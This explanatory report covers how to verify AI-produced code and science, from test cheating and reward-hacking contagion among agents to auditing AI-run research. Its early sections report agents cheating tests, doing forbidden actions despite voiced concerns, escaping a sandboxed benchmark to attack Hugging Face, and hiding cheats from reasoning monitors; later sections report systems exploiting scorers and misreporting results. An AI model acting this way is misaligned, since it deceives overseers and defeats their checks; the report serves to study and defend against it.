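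Other organisations have found cheating by searching the records of tests run for other purposes. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, examined cybersecurity tests in which nobody had asked the models to cheat. According to The Decoder, every frontier model AISI tested tried to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway. AISI used an AI monitor to find cheating and calls its figures lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm each case that its search tool found, but it may also have missed some. One type of cheating NIST looked for was solving a task with information that the agent was not meant to have and would not have in real use. Code produced this way may well be correct, in which case the pass is misleading only as evidence that the agent could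 solve a new problem.

Cheating can also do harm outside the test. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity benchmark escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, in which they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

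### How cheating spreads between agents

When agents share their work, one agent's cheating can lead others to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. It could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code to pass that test, which its instructions forbade.

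When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each member's code from the previous round and whether it had been accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Seeing one accepted cheat also raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%.

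Some agents cheated before they had seen anyone else do so. In the first round, when the shared file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who worked without it.

Catching a cheat did not always stop agents that saw it from cheating too. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat themselves, even though nearly all the cheats were marked as rejected. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, and some wrote this in their reasoning. But a rejected cheat still shows an agent how to get past the test, which would explain why rejection helped only partly.

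Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating. When one cheater was present and nobody objected, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team's chat that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after a second warning only 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. By the rule of three, 84 trials without cheating support a cheating rate below about 3.6%, but only in similar situations. Gray Swan caught the same model cheating in tests that cover other situations. OpenAI's newest models had the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests, while the older OpenAI models in Vaid's experiments cheated often. A low rate in one set of tests therefore does not establish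 a low rate in another.

These experiments made cheating unusually tempting, because no honest program could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The results therefore don't measure how often cheating starts in ordinary teams of agents. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

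### Why reading the AI's reasoning is not enough

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. If training also rewards or penalises what the model writes there, the signs can become rarer while the cheating continues.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any model it released, in which the training also acted on the model's written reasoning. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with cheating became 26% more frequent. The share of cheats not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, this share stayed about the same, which suggests that the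 pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

A developer who counted only the cheats that the model mentioned would have wrongly concluded that it was cheating less. At the start, the model mentioned about 89 of every 100 cheats. If the number of cheats rose by 26%, like the features associated with them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 80 of those 126, so the count of mentioned cheats would have fallen by 10%.

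### Making a pass harder to get by cheating

The most direct remedy is to hide some tests from the AI. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. A software team can let the AI work with 20 visible tests and run another 300, picked at random from real use, on the finished program. If all 300 pass, the rule of three applies again, because the AI could not adjust the program to them.

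Hidden tests lose value if the AI can keep trying to pass them. Suppose the team picks 300 new inputs for each version of the program, rejects up to nine versions and accepts the first one that passes every test. This gives the AI up to ten chances to get a bad version accepted. To keep the total risk of that at 5%, the team can allow a risk of only 0.5% for each version, which raises the limit from 3/*n*, or 1%, to about 5.3/*n*, or 1.8%. Even this limit no longer holds if the team reuses the same 300 inputs and gives the AI the results, because the inputs are then in effect visible tests.

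Hidden tests can also miss cases that their writer didn't think of. If the writer thinks only of English names, 300 hidden tests are no better than 20 visible ones at finding the program that counts bytes. A different kind of check may find the fault, such as a property-based test that uses every script or a maintainer's review of the code. For small and critical parts of a program, Amrollahi and colleagues prefer a machine-checked proof against an explicit specification. A second check helps most when the AI can't revise its work to pass it. In the earlier example with 100 attempts, a second, independent check that accepts 1% of wrong programs would leave about 3 of the 317. Correct programs would again make up 99% of those accepted, provided that a program that fails the second check doesn't get another try.

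The team also needs a record of failed attempts, including those from abandoned and restarted runs. Without it, nobody can tell whether a program passed on the first attempt or was the best of a hundred attempts. Vaid's results give a reason to keep this record away from the agents, since they can still learn to cheat from a rejected cheat in a shared file. It may also help to start each task with a fresh agent. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the cheating rate was 39%.

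Finally, agents need an acceptable way to report that a test is wrong. Adding a note to the shared record that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A team that counts an honest report of a faulty test as a failure gives its agents a reason to cheat and loses the chance to fix the test.

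## Checking scientific claims against data and experiments

Checking a claim about a disease, a material or people's behaviour requires comparing it with measurements, and new measurements take time and money, whereas a programmer can rerun a doubtful program in seconds. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that this makes AI agents riskier in data analysis than in programming. A failed test rules out a wrong program, but reanalysing the same data only adds another result to choose from.

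Researchers gave two AI agents the same data from a US health survey, including vitamin D levels in the blood and scores on a depression questionnaire. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer depressive symptoms, and the other to find no link. Both had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, but they could choose which people to include, what to adjust for and how to calculate the depression score.

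Both agents succeeded. The first found that the score, which runs from 0 to 27, fell by 0.045 points for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood. The *p*-value for this result was 0.0006, meaning that if there were no link, a single planned analysis would give a result at least this strong about six times in 10,000. The second agent found no significant link.

The two agents' results conflict less than their conclusions do. In the same units, the second agent's 95% confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out the link. But a reader who saw only one report could not have known what the agent had been trying to find.

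### From a fixed plan to another laboratory

Four steps protect against different errors, and each usually costs more than the one before.

**Researchers can fix the hypothesis and the analysis in advance.** In a *preregistration*, they publish a dated plan before they see the data, stating the hypothesis, which participants they will include and which test they will run. This stops them, or their AI, from picking the analysis that gives the answer they want. Every extra analysis raises the chance of a false positive, and an AI agent can run thousands of them.

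Preregistering an analysis plan is most convincing when the data don't exist yet. If the data were already public, the registration date means little, because the agent could have analysed them first. Writing a plan takes a few days, and the plan can still be bad.

The choice of analysis can greatly affect a result, even when nobody is trying to reach a particular answer. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes SCORE, a project that checked published research in the social and behavioural sciences. For each of 100 papers, at least five analysts independently studied the same question with the same data. Only 34% of their analyses found almost the same effect size as the paper, although 74% reached the same conclusion. An AI agent can run many reasonable analyses with little effort and report all of them. Fa and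 Culjak want agents to be used this way, to try to refute a result before anyone publishes it.

**Recomputing the result in independent code** exposes programming slips and wrongly copied numbers. A second person or AI writes new code from the plan and runs it on the same data. This may take only hours, but it requires the data, which the SCORE teams could obtain for just 24% of 600 papers. They tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers and got exactly the published result for 54% and at least roughly that result for 74%. The rate of exact reproduction was 77% when the original researchers had shared both data and code, and 11% when the teams had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

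Recomputing doesn't test the choice of analysis, so two careful programmers would confirm both of the vitamin D results.

**Testing on data the AI never saw.** Any large dataset contains accidental patterns, and an AI that searches it will find some. If researchers set aside part of the data at the start, they can test the AI's findings on that part, where accidental patterns will usually disappear. This leaves less data to search, and, as with hidden software tests, researchers can use the reserved part properly only once.

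A language model may also have been trained on a public dataset, or on papers about it. Using only training data from before a cut-off date helps, because researchers can then compare the model's predictions with what others discovered later. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* reports that the company Insilico Medicine trained its model this way when it looked for proteins that a new lung drug could act on.

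**Replication in another laboratory** means that other people repeat the study and make new measurements. This can catch chance results and also faults peculiar to one laboratory, such as contaminated cells or a badly calibrated instrument, which would also affect any data that laboratory had held back for testing. A replication can cost as much as the original study or more. The SCORE project, which did far more than replications, began in 2019, involved 865 researchers and published its main results in April 2026.

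*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives the results of SCORE's replications of 164 papers. Reviewers approved each plan in advance, and a typical replication was large enough to have a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. For 49% of the papers, the replication found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The typical correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Some of the other 51% of papers may still be right, since a replication can also go wrong, and people's behaviour may have changed since the original study. The success rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 29% to 75% across thirteen criteria. The original papers date from 2009 to 2018, before AI agents did research, so the rate for AI findings could be quite different.

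Even a claim that passed all four steps might not show a cause. Depressed people may go outside less, and so make less vitamin D from sunlight. To find out whether vitamin D prevents depression, researchers have to randomly assign people to take it or a placebo. Olivia Okereke and colleagues did this with more than 18,000 American adults for about five years, and reported in 2020 that vitamin D made no difference. Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's findings about nature as hypotheses until someone has tested them in an experiment.

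### Why more hypotheses need stricter checks

The formula for the worth of a pass also applies to experiments. The share of correct outputs that pass becomes the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real effect, and the false acceptance rate becomes the false positive rate. Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true, with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. Then suppose an AI adds 9,000 false hypotheses, so that only 0.5% of the total are true.

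| | 1,000 hypotheses, 5% true | 10,000 hypotheses, 0.5% true |
|---|---|---|
| True hypotheses that test positive | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| False hypotheses that test positive | 47.5 of 950 | 497.5 of 9,950 |
| Share of positives that are true | 46% | 7% |
| True positives left after one replication | 32 | 32 |
| False positives left after one replication | 2.4 | 24.9 |
| Share of replicated positives that are true | 93% | 56% |

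With the larger set of hypotheses, a replicated finding is only slightly more likely to be true than false. A second replication would raise the share of findings that are true to 95%, but this would take about 594 replications in all, compared with about 88 for a single round with the smaller set. Only about 26 of the 50 true hypotheses would pass all three tests, because each test misses a fifth of the true hypotheses that reach it.

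Positive results become less reliable because a smaller share of the hypotheses are true, not because more are tested. If 5% of the AI's additional ideas were true, 46% of positive results would still be true, and science would make ten times as many discoveries. But producing an idea now takes almost no effort, so people have less reason to drop poor ones before testing. A filter that removed nine in ten false hypotheses and kept all the true ones would raise the share of positive results that are true from 7% to about 45%.

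A stricter threshold in the first test has the same effect. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, about 50 false hypotheses pass instead of 497.5, but each test needs about 70% more data to keep 80% power. Collecting that extra data for 10,000 laboratory experiments costs far more than replicating the about 537 positives. When the data already exist, the stricter threshold is cheaper. For example, geneticists who compare about a million DNA variants with a disease accept only *p*-values below 0.00000005, which is 5% divided by a million.

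All these figures assume that the two laboratories make independent errors, which is wrong if both use the same misleading test.

### Drugs proposed by Co-Scientist and Robin

In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on two AI systems that propose hypotheses: Co-Scientist, from Google, and Robin, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. Both systems suggested new uses for existing drugs, and scientists tested some of the suggestions in cells.

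Co-Scientist is a group of AI agents that propose ideas, criticise them and rank them in tournaments. It suggested drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts helped choose which drugs to test, and some of those tested acted against cancer cells in particular laboratory cell lines. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) uses this case to show how to avoid claiming more than the evidence supports. Saying that Co-Scientist discovered new leukaemia treatments would overstate the results, because a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may also kill healthy cells, or may never reach a high enough concentration in a patient.

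Another test used an unpublished discovery by José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was the mechanism they had found, in which the DNA uses the tails of different viruses. This was a good test because the answer could not have been in the training data. However, the group had published a paper in 2023 showing that this DNA takes viral tails, so Co-Scientist had less to work out than it first appeared.

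Robin needs only the name of a disease. In *Robin*, the preprint that came before the *Nature* paper, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave it dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Certain cells in the retina normally swallow and digest waste, and Robin proposed looking for drugs that make them swallow more. It suggested and ranked 30 existing drugs.

People carried out the experiments. They treated a laboratory line of retinal cells with the top five candidates (one of them a pair of drugs) and added tiny beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them. Robin had suggested fragments of light-sensing cells, which are closer to what retinal cells swallow in the eye, but the team used beads because it had them available. The compound Y-27632 increased the uptake. Robin then suggested more drugs based on this result, and the team tested ten. The best was ripasudil,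 which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

Robin's data-analysis agent calculated that ripasudil increased the uptake 7.5-fold, while a scientist who analysed the same data got 1.75-fold. Both found an increase, but anyone deciding whether to develop the drug would want to know which figure is right. Ghareeb and colleagues describe one difference between the two methods, a correction for background light, but say this light was minimal, so the gap remains unexplained. The comparison between the two drugs is also weak, because the team used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. They acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need other doses.

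Robin's proposal was partly new. Its literature search had found one paper that already showed Y-27632 improving uptake in retinal cells from human donors, but according to Ghareeb and colleagues, nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration.

The preprint calls ripasudil "a novel treatment", though the study did not test it in patients or even in animals with the disease. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *Nature* version adds tests in primary human cells, which come directly from human tissue. That makes the result more relevant to patients, but Nature Asia notes that such treatments would still have to pass preclinical tests and clinical trials. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) adds that both groups presented only biological data and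 mostly simple hypotheses, namely that a given drug will work for a given disease.

### The dispute over A-Lab's new materials

In some laboratories robots do the experiments too. At A-Lab, part of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, robots mix and heat powders to make compounds that a computer has predicted, then measure each product by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and software compares this pattern with the one expected from the intended compound. If the patterns don't match, the software changes the recipe. In November 2023 the A-Lab team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days, according to Chemistry World.

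Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials was new. They examined 36 products that the team had classed as full successes and found errors in the analysis of 35. For 18 products, the expected pattern matched the measured one very poorly. Three compounds were already in the main database of known crystals.

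The most common error, in 24 products, concerned the order of the atoms. In A-Lab's predicted compounds, each element has its own fixed positions, but in many known materials, two elements share the same positions at random. For example, one predicted compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen should produce an additional peak at an angle of about 21°. The measured pattern lacked this peak, which suggests that A-Lab had made a disordered mixture that chemists already knew. Five other products were probably disordered compounds that chemists had described in the 1980s.

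A-Lab's definition of "new" did not exclude these cases. It counted a compound as new if a database called the Materials Project listed it as theoretical, meaning that it was missing from the database of known crystals. But the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, so an ordered version of a known disordered material could look new.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, first replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. He conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality" analysis of the X-ray patterns, as quoted in VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. In the team's later *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and judged that the platform had been right about 36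 of 40 reported successes and that the other four were inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed this work.

The critics examined 36 products and found faults in the analysis of 35, while the authors confirmed 36 of 40. The correction settles the question of novelty in the critics' favour, since the authors no longer claim that the materials were new to science. The two sides still disagree about how many products A-Lab identified correctly, perhaps partly because they differ on whether a disordered version counts as the compound that A-Lab was trying to make.

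In 2026 A-Lab makes battery materials. Recatala Gomez (2026) describes it as combining X-ray diffraction with a second measurement, energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy, which shows which elements a sample contains. The spectroscopy should help detect leftover ingredients and mixtures, but it can't by itself correct the most common error of 2023, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound contain the same elements in the same proportions.

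### Rentosertib, from AI design to Phase 3

A-Lab could test a recipe in hours, but testing a drug takes years, even when AI designs it quickly. Rentosertib is Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills people within a few years of diagnosis. The company used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing the molecule. The other dates come mostly from Proffitt (2026), *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

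| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Insilico identifies the target |
| About 18 months later | It chooses the molecule to develop |
| June 2025 | It publishes the Phase 2a results |
| September 2026 | The first patient in the Phase 3 trial receives a dose |
| November 2028 | The last patient is due to join |
| December 2029 | Insilico expects the first results |
| September 2030 | Regulators could approve the drug |

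The AI-assisted design took about a year and a half out of nearly eleven years. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic". Even if the design had taken no time, approval would not come before 2029.

The trials are slow because each one tests something the previous one couldn't. Phase 1 tested whether 78 healthy people tolerated the drug. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that 71 patients in Phase 2a took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main purpose was again to test safety, but doctors also measured how much air the patients could breathe out after a deep breath. Patients taking 60 milligrams once a day gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports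 that the placebo group lost 20.3 millilitres.

The difference of about 119 millilitres is encouraging but uncertain, because each group had only about 18 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the placebo group runs from a loss of 116.1 millilitres to a gain of 75.6. If the drug group's figure is about as uncertain, the margin of error on the difference is about 136 millilitres, which is more than the difference. The quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

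Insilico skipped the larger Phase 2b trial that often comes next and went straight to Phase 3 in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The new trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. Patients are randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo, so the groups should differ only by chance. Neither patients nor doctors know who is taking which, so their hopes can't bias the results in the drug's favour. AI can help to choose hospitals or find patients sooner, but the trial still has to follow each patient for the full 52 weeks to measure how their lungs change over that time.

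### Why an experiment never proves a theory

If the Phase 3 trial succeeds, it will be strong evidence that rentosertib helps patients like those in the trial, though no experiment can prove this with mathematical certainty.

One reason is that a prediction never follows from a theory alone. It also depends on *auxiliary assumptions* about the instruments, the samples and the surroundings. When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the theory or in any of these assumptions. In the 1840s, the planet Uranus was not where Newton's law of gravity said it should be. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the law, gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets, and calculated where another one must be. Observers found Neptune there in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, but nobody ever found it. The fault was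 in Newton's law, and Einstein's theory of general relativity explained the orbit in 1915.

Successful predictions depend on such assumptions too. Robin's result supports a treatment for blindness only if cells swallowing beads in a dish are a good stand-in for cells clearing waste in an eye. Replications depend on them as well. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* gives the example of a 2009 study that showed Americans material about President Obama. Someone repeating it today could use Obama again or the current president, and the right choice depends on which features of the original mattered.

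A successful prediction may also be weak evidence for a theory because a rival theory predicts the same result. If both theories made the result equally likely, it doesn't change the odds between them. For example, tin and antimony atoms scatter X-rays almost identically, so the ordered and disordered versions of A-Lab's compound of lead, tin and antimony have nearly the same pattern. Even a perfect match with the ordered version would be hardly any evidence for it over the disordered one. For the compound of magnesium and nickel, the peak at 21° does distinguish the two versions, so it is worth looking for. Leeman and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims a new material to explain why known ones can't account for the data. An AI could help by listing rival explanations, but it may leave out the right one. The right theory may not even exist yet, as general relativity didn't in 1846.

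Finally, a theory usually covers more cases than anyone can test. Newton's law of gravity had passed every test for more than a century before Mercury's orbit raised doubts, and it still works for most purposes. The Phase 3 trial of rentosertib has similar limits. Even if all 320 patients took the drug and none had a particular serious side effect, the rule of three would support only a rate below about 1%. The actual bound will be weaker because some patients will take a placebo. A year of treatment also can't reveal harm that appears only after five years. Zhavoronkov believes that the same target could matter in more than 60 conditions, and perhaps in ageing. Success in pulmonary fibrosis would make this more plausible, but the other conditions would need their own trials.

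## Auditing research that an AI carried out from start to finish

An *end-to-end research system* is an AI system that chooses a question, runs the study and writes the paper with little human help. Most of these systems work on problems in computing, where they can run every experiment themselves. Checking one of their papers means checking every stage of the research, because the AI may have made an early mistake and then written a convincing paper based on it.

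AI systems that carry out research from start to finish can write papers faster than anyone can read them. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours and another that produced papers for about $15 each. By June 2026, when the survey's coverage ends, AI was good at structured tasks such as retrieving papers, routine coding and drafting text, but unreliable at finding new ideas, running research-level experiments and judging results. End-to-end systems did not yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences and journals. AI has since gone well beyond this in mathematics, where research needs no experiments and a proof assistant can check the result.

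### How much research Claude leads at Anthropic

AI companies also use AI in their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, estimates that the company's model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous). At level 4, the AI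 does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. None of the work reached level 5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

Claude both gathered and graded the evidence, so any tendency to overrate or underrate its own part would affect the result. The figure also measures how much work Claude led, not how much it got right.

METR, the group that asked maintainers to review AI-written patches, analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI's help (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according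 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### Four questions to ask about a paper

When the paper, code and logs are available, an auditor can go through the claims one at a time. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, propose a standard called Chain-of-Evidence, under which every claim must lead back through recorded steps to its source. An auditor who applies it asks four questions:

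1. Does each cited work exist, and does it support the sentence that cites it? The auditor looks the work up in a scholarly database and reads the relevant passage.
2. Does the method described match the code? The auditor reads the two side by side.
3. Does each reported number match the logs? The auditor finds the recorded output and, if possible, reruns the code.
4. Does the conclusion follow? The auditor lists the numbers and methods it relies on and asks whether they are enough to support it.

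Meng and colleagues at Google automated part of this procedure. They compared five end-to-end systems, including their own, ScientistOne. All five used the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system worked three times on each of the same five computing problems, such as finding the cheapest way to send data between cloud servers, which produced 75 papers in total. A fixed program scored each solution.

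| System | Invented references | Score confirmed by a rerun | Method matches code | Code breaks the task's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 0 of 337 | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 21 of 222 | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 42 of 201 | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 3 of 196 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 | 10 of 15 |

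The rerun column covers only four of the problems, because scores on the fifth depend on how fast the computer is.

**References.** DeepScientist invented 21% of its references. Both DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote references from the model's memory, whereas the two systems that invented none took theirs from a database. All three of AutoResearchClaw's bad references repeated one mistake, a real paper listed under the wrong title in a file that came with the software. The audit tested only whether each cited work exists, not whether it supports the claim it is cited for, so ScientistOne's perfect result doesn't show that its citations are accurate.

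In one paper, AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39 for code that scored 22.79. The higher score came from a side experiment with another version of the program. AutoResearchClaw once reported 1,538,006.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, in a paper that was otherwise internally consistent. Some reruns of the code failed for less serious reasons, such as a missing file that made the program crash. A failed rerun therefore shows that a number lacks support, but not always that the number is wrong.

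AutoResearchClaw writes the code in one stage and the paper in another, and the paper-writing stage isn't given information about how the code works. One of its papers describes a quick estimate that avoids running a full simulation, but the code has no such estimate and runs the full simulation every time. The reported score was within about 3% of the rerun, so checking the score alone would hardly have raised suspicion, but anyone who rebuilt the method from the paper would get a different program.

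ScientistOne made the same kind of mistake once. It described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" with a search guided by a language model, but its code followed fixed rules and never called a language model. *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), Google's blog post about the work, uses nearly the same phrase as an example of what the rival systems wrote.

One problem was to arrange a table so that neighbouring rows begin with the same text, which lets a language model reuse earlier work. Three systems, including ScientistOne, raised their scores by moving values into the wrong columns. The scoring program counted rows and characters but didn't check that each value had stayed in its column. Five AI judges examined each solution, and the audit recorded a rule violation only if a majority objected. Only one objected to ScientistOne's code, so the results table lists 0 violations for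 it, even though Meng and colleagues say in a footnote that the code contains the exploit. They attribute most of AI Scientist-v2's ten violations to a poor fit between that system and the tasks, and advise against comparing it with the others on rule violations or methods.

**Conclusions.** None of the automated checks covers the fourth question, and the audit paper itself shows why someone should ask it. Its results contradict its claim that all the systems matched or beat human experts on all five problems. On the cloud problem, where lower costs are better, the human solution cost 626.24, while the best solutions from three of the AI systems cost 627.11, 690.37 and 734.28. ScientistOne did beat the human result on every problem.

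### How far to trust the comparison

Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, designed the audit and adapted the four rival systems to the problems. They gave the rivals generous time limits and reran crashed runs, but accept that the rivals' own developers might have got better results from them.

ScientistOne also had an advantage similar to that of an AI that can see the software tests its code must pass. Before finishing a paper, it discards solutions flagged for breaking the rules and compares each claim with its source. The audit then looks for many of the same faults. Building in these checks is sensible, but the audit results are weaker evidence about faults that neither the system nor the audit looks for. The sample is also small. Even if the 12 papers were chosen at random, successful reruns of all of them would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%.

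The faults in the rival systems are better established, because people confirmed every invented reference, failed score and rule violation that the automated checks flagged. Nobody measured how many faults the checks missed, so the true fault rates are probably higher for all five systems.

### What other systems let an auditor see

An auditor needs more than the finished paper. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, August 2026) examined what the developers of 24 systems had made public. They had released the code for 20 systems, but for only nine had they released the random seeds or execution records that an auditor needs to reproduce a particular run. For 16, they had explained how they chose which results to report.

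Ding and colleagues also asked what decides the next step in systems that work in a loop, using each result to plan another experiment. They call a loop externally validated if something outside the system, such as a physical measurement or an independent checker, decides whether to revise the hypothesis. Nine systems had a loop or claimed to have one. Seven of these relied on an internal score or similar signal, and the developers of another had released no evidence of how its loop worked. The only externally validated loop belonged to CAMEO, a 2020 system for studying materials that doesn't use a language model, and none of the 22 more recent systems had one.

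Without an outside check, a system that plans by its own score can take hundreds of steps that improve the score without learning anything true. ChatBattery, another of the systems, came close to having such a check, because chemists made the battery material it proposed. But they tested only the final candidate, so the system could not use the result to correct its earlier steps.

The finding applies to this sample, which is mostly systems for AI research. The survey also discusses Robin, which is not among the 24. Robin used laboratory results to choose its second set of drugs, although people ran the experiments. The classifications are also rough. A second reader, who saw only the abstracts, agreed with the first on the level of autonomy for only five of ten systems, partly for that reason.

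### Four attempts and where they failed

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes in more detail how such research goes wrong. Trehan and Chopra used six AI agents to turn ideas for machine-learning research into papers. Four ideas reached the experimental stage, and one became a paper.

| Idea | Outcome | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Getting AI agents to cooperate without having trained together | Failed while running the experiments | The AI fell back on familiar software and moved away from the plan |
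| Planning ahead in an environment with random events | Failed at evaluation | The AI replaced the planned method with a simpler one and ran it with a single random seed |
| Changing what a model of its surroundings learns to predict well | Failed at evaluation | The plan assumed a fixed dataset, but the method has to collect new data as it learns |
| Detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards | Accepted by a conference | The AI lost track of earlier decisions, and a person had to notice faulty output |

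In the second attempt, the AI hit time limits when training was only 1% complete. It then rewrote the program to use a simpler method and called the change more efficient. The program no longer tested the original idea, and anyone who checked only whether it ran would have missed this.

The agents also declared success when experiments had plainly failed. Trehan and Chopra traced this partly to the evaluating agent, which read summaries written by the agent that had run the experiment. They recommend evaluating the raw logs instead. The Chain-of-Evidence procedure compares numbers with recorded output for the same reason.

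The successful paper reported that one way of detecting such attempts doesn't work well. It appeared at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required an AI as first author and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. People still chose the ideas, stopped most of the failing experiments and edited the text to tone down its claims. But on the conference's form, Trehan and Chopra rated the writing as at least 95% AI and described their own part as a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing, so audits also need to check statements that an AI worked alone.

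Four attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the models date from 2025. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but auditors can still use the list to decide where to look.

### Discovering laws that nobody has published

ARIA, the British research agency, built five virtual worlds with invented laws to test whether an AI can discover something that was not in its training data. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a system called Albert, which used simulated instruments and had up to 24 hours to find about five hidden rules in each world. ARIA knows the rules, so it has ground truth, which scientists studying the real world lack.

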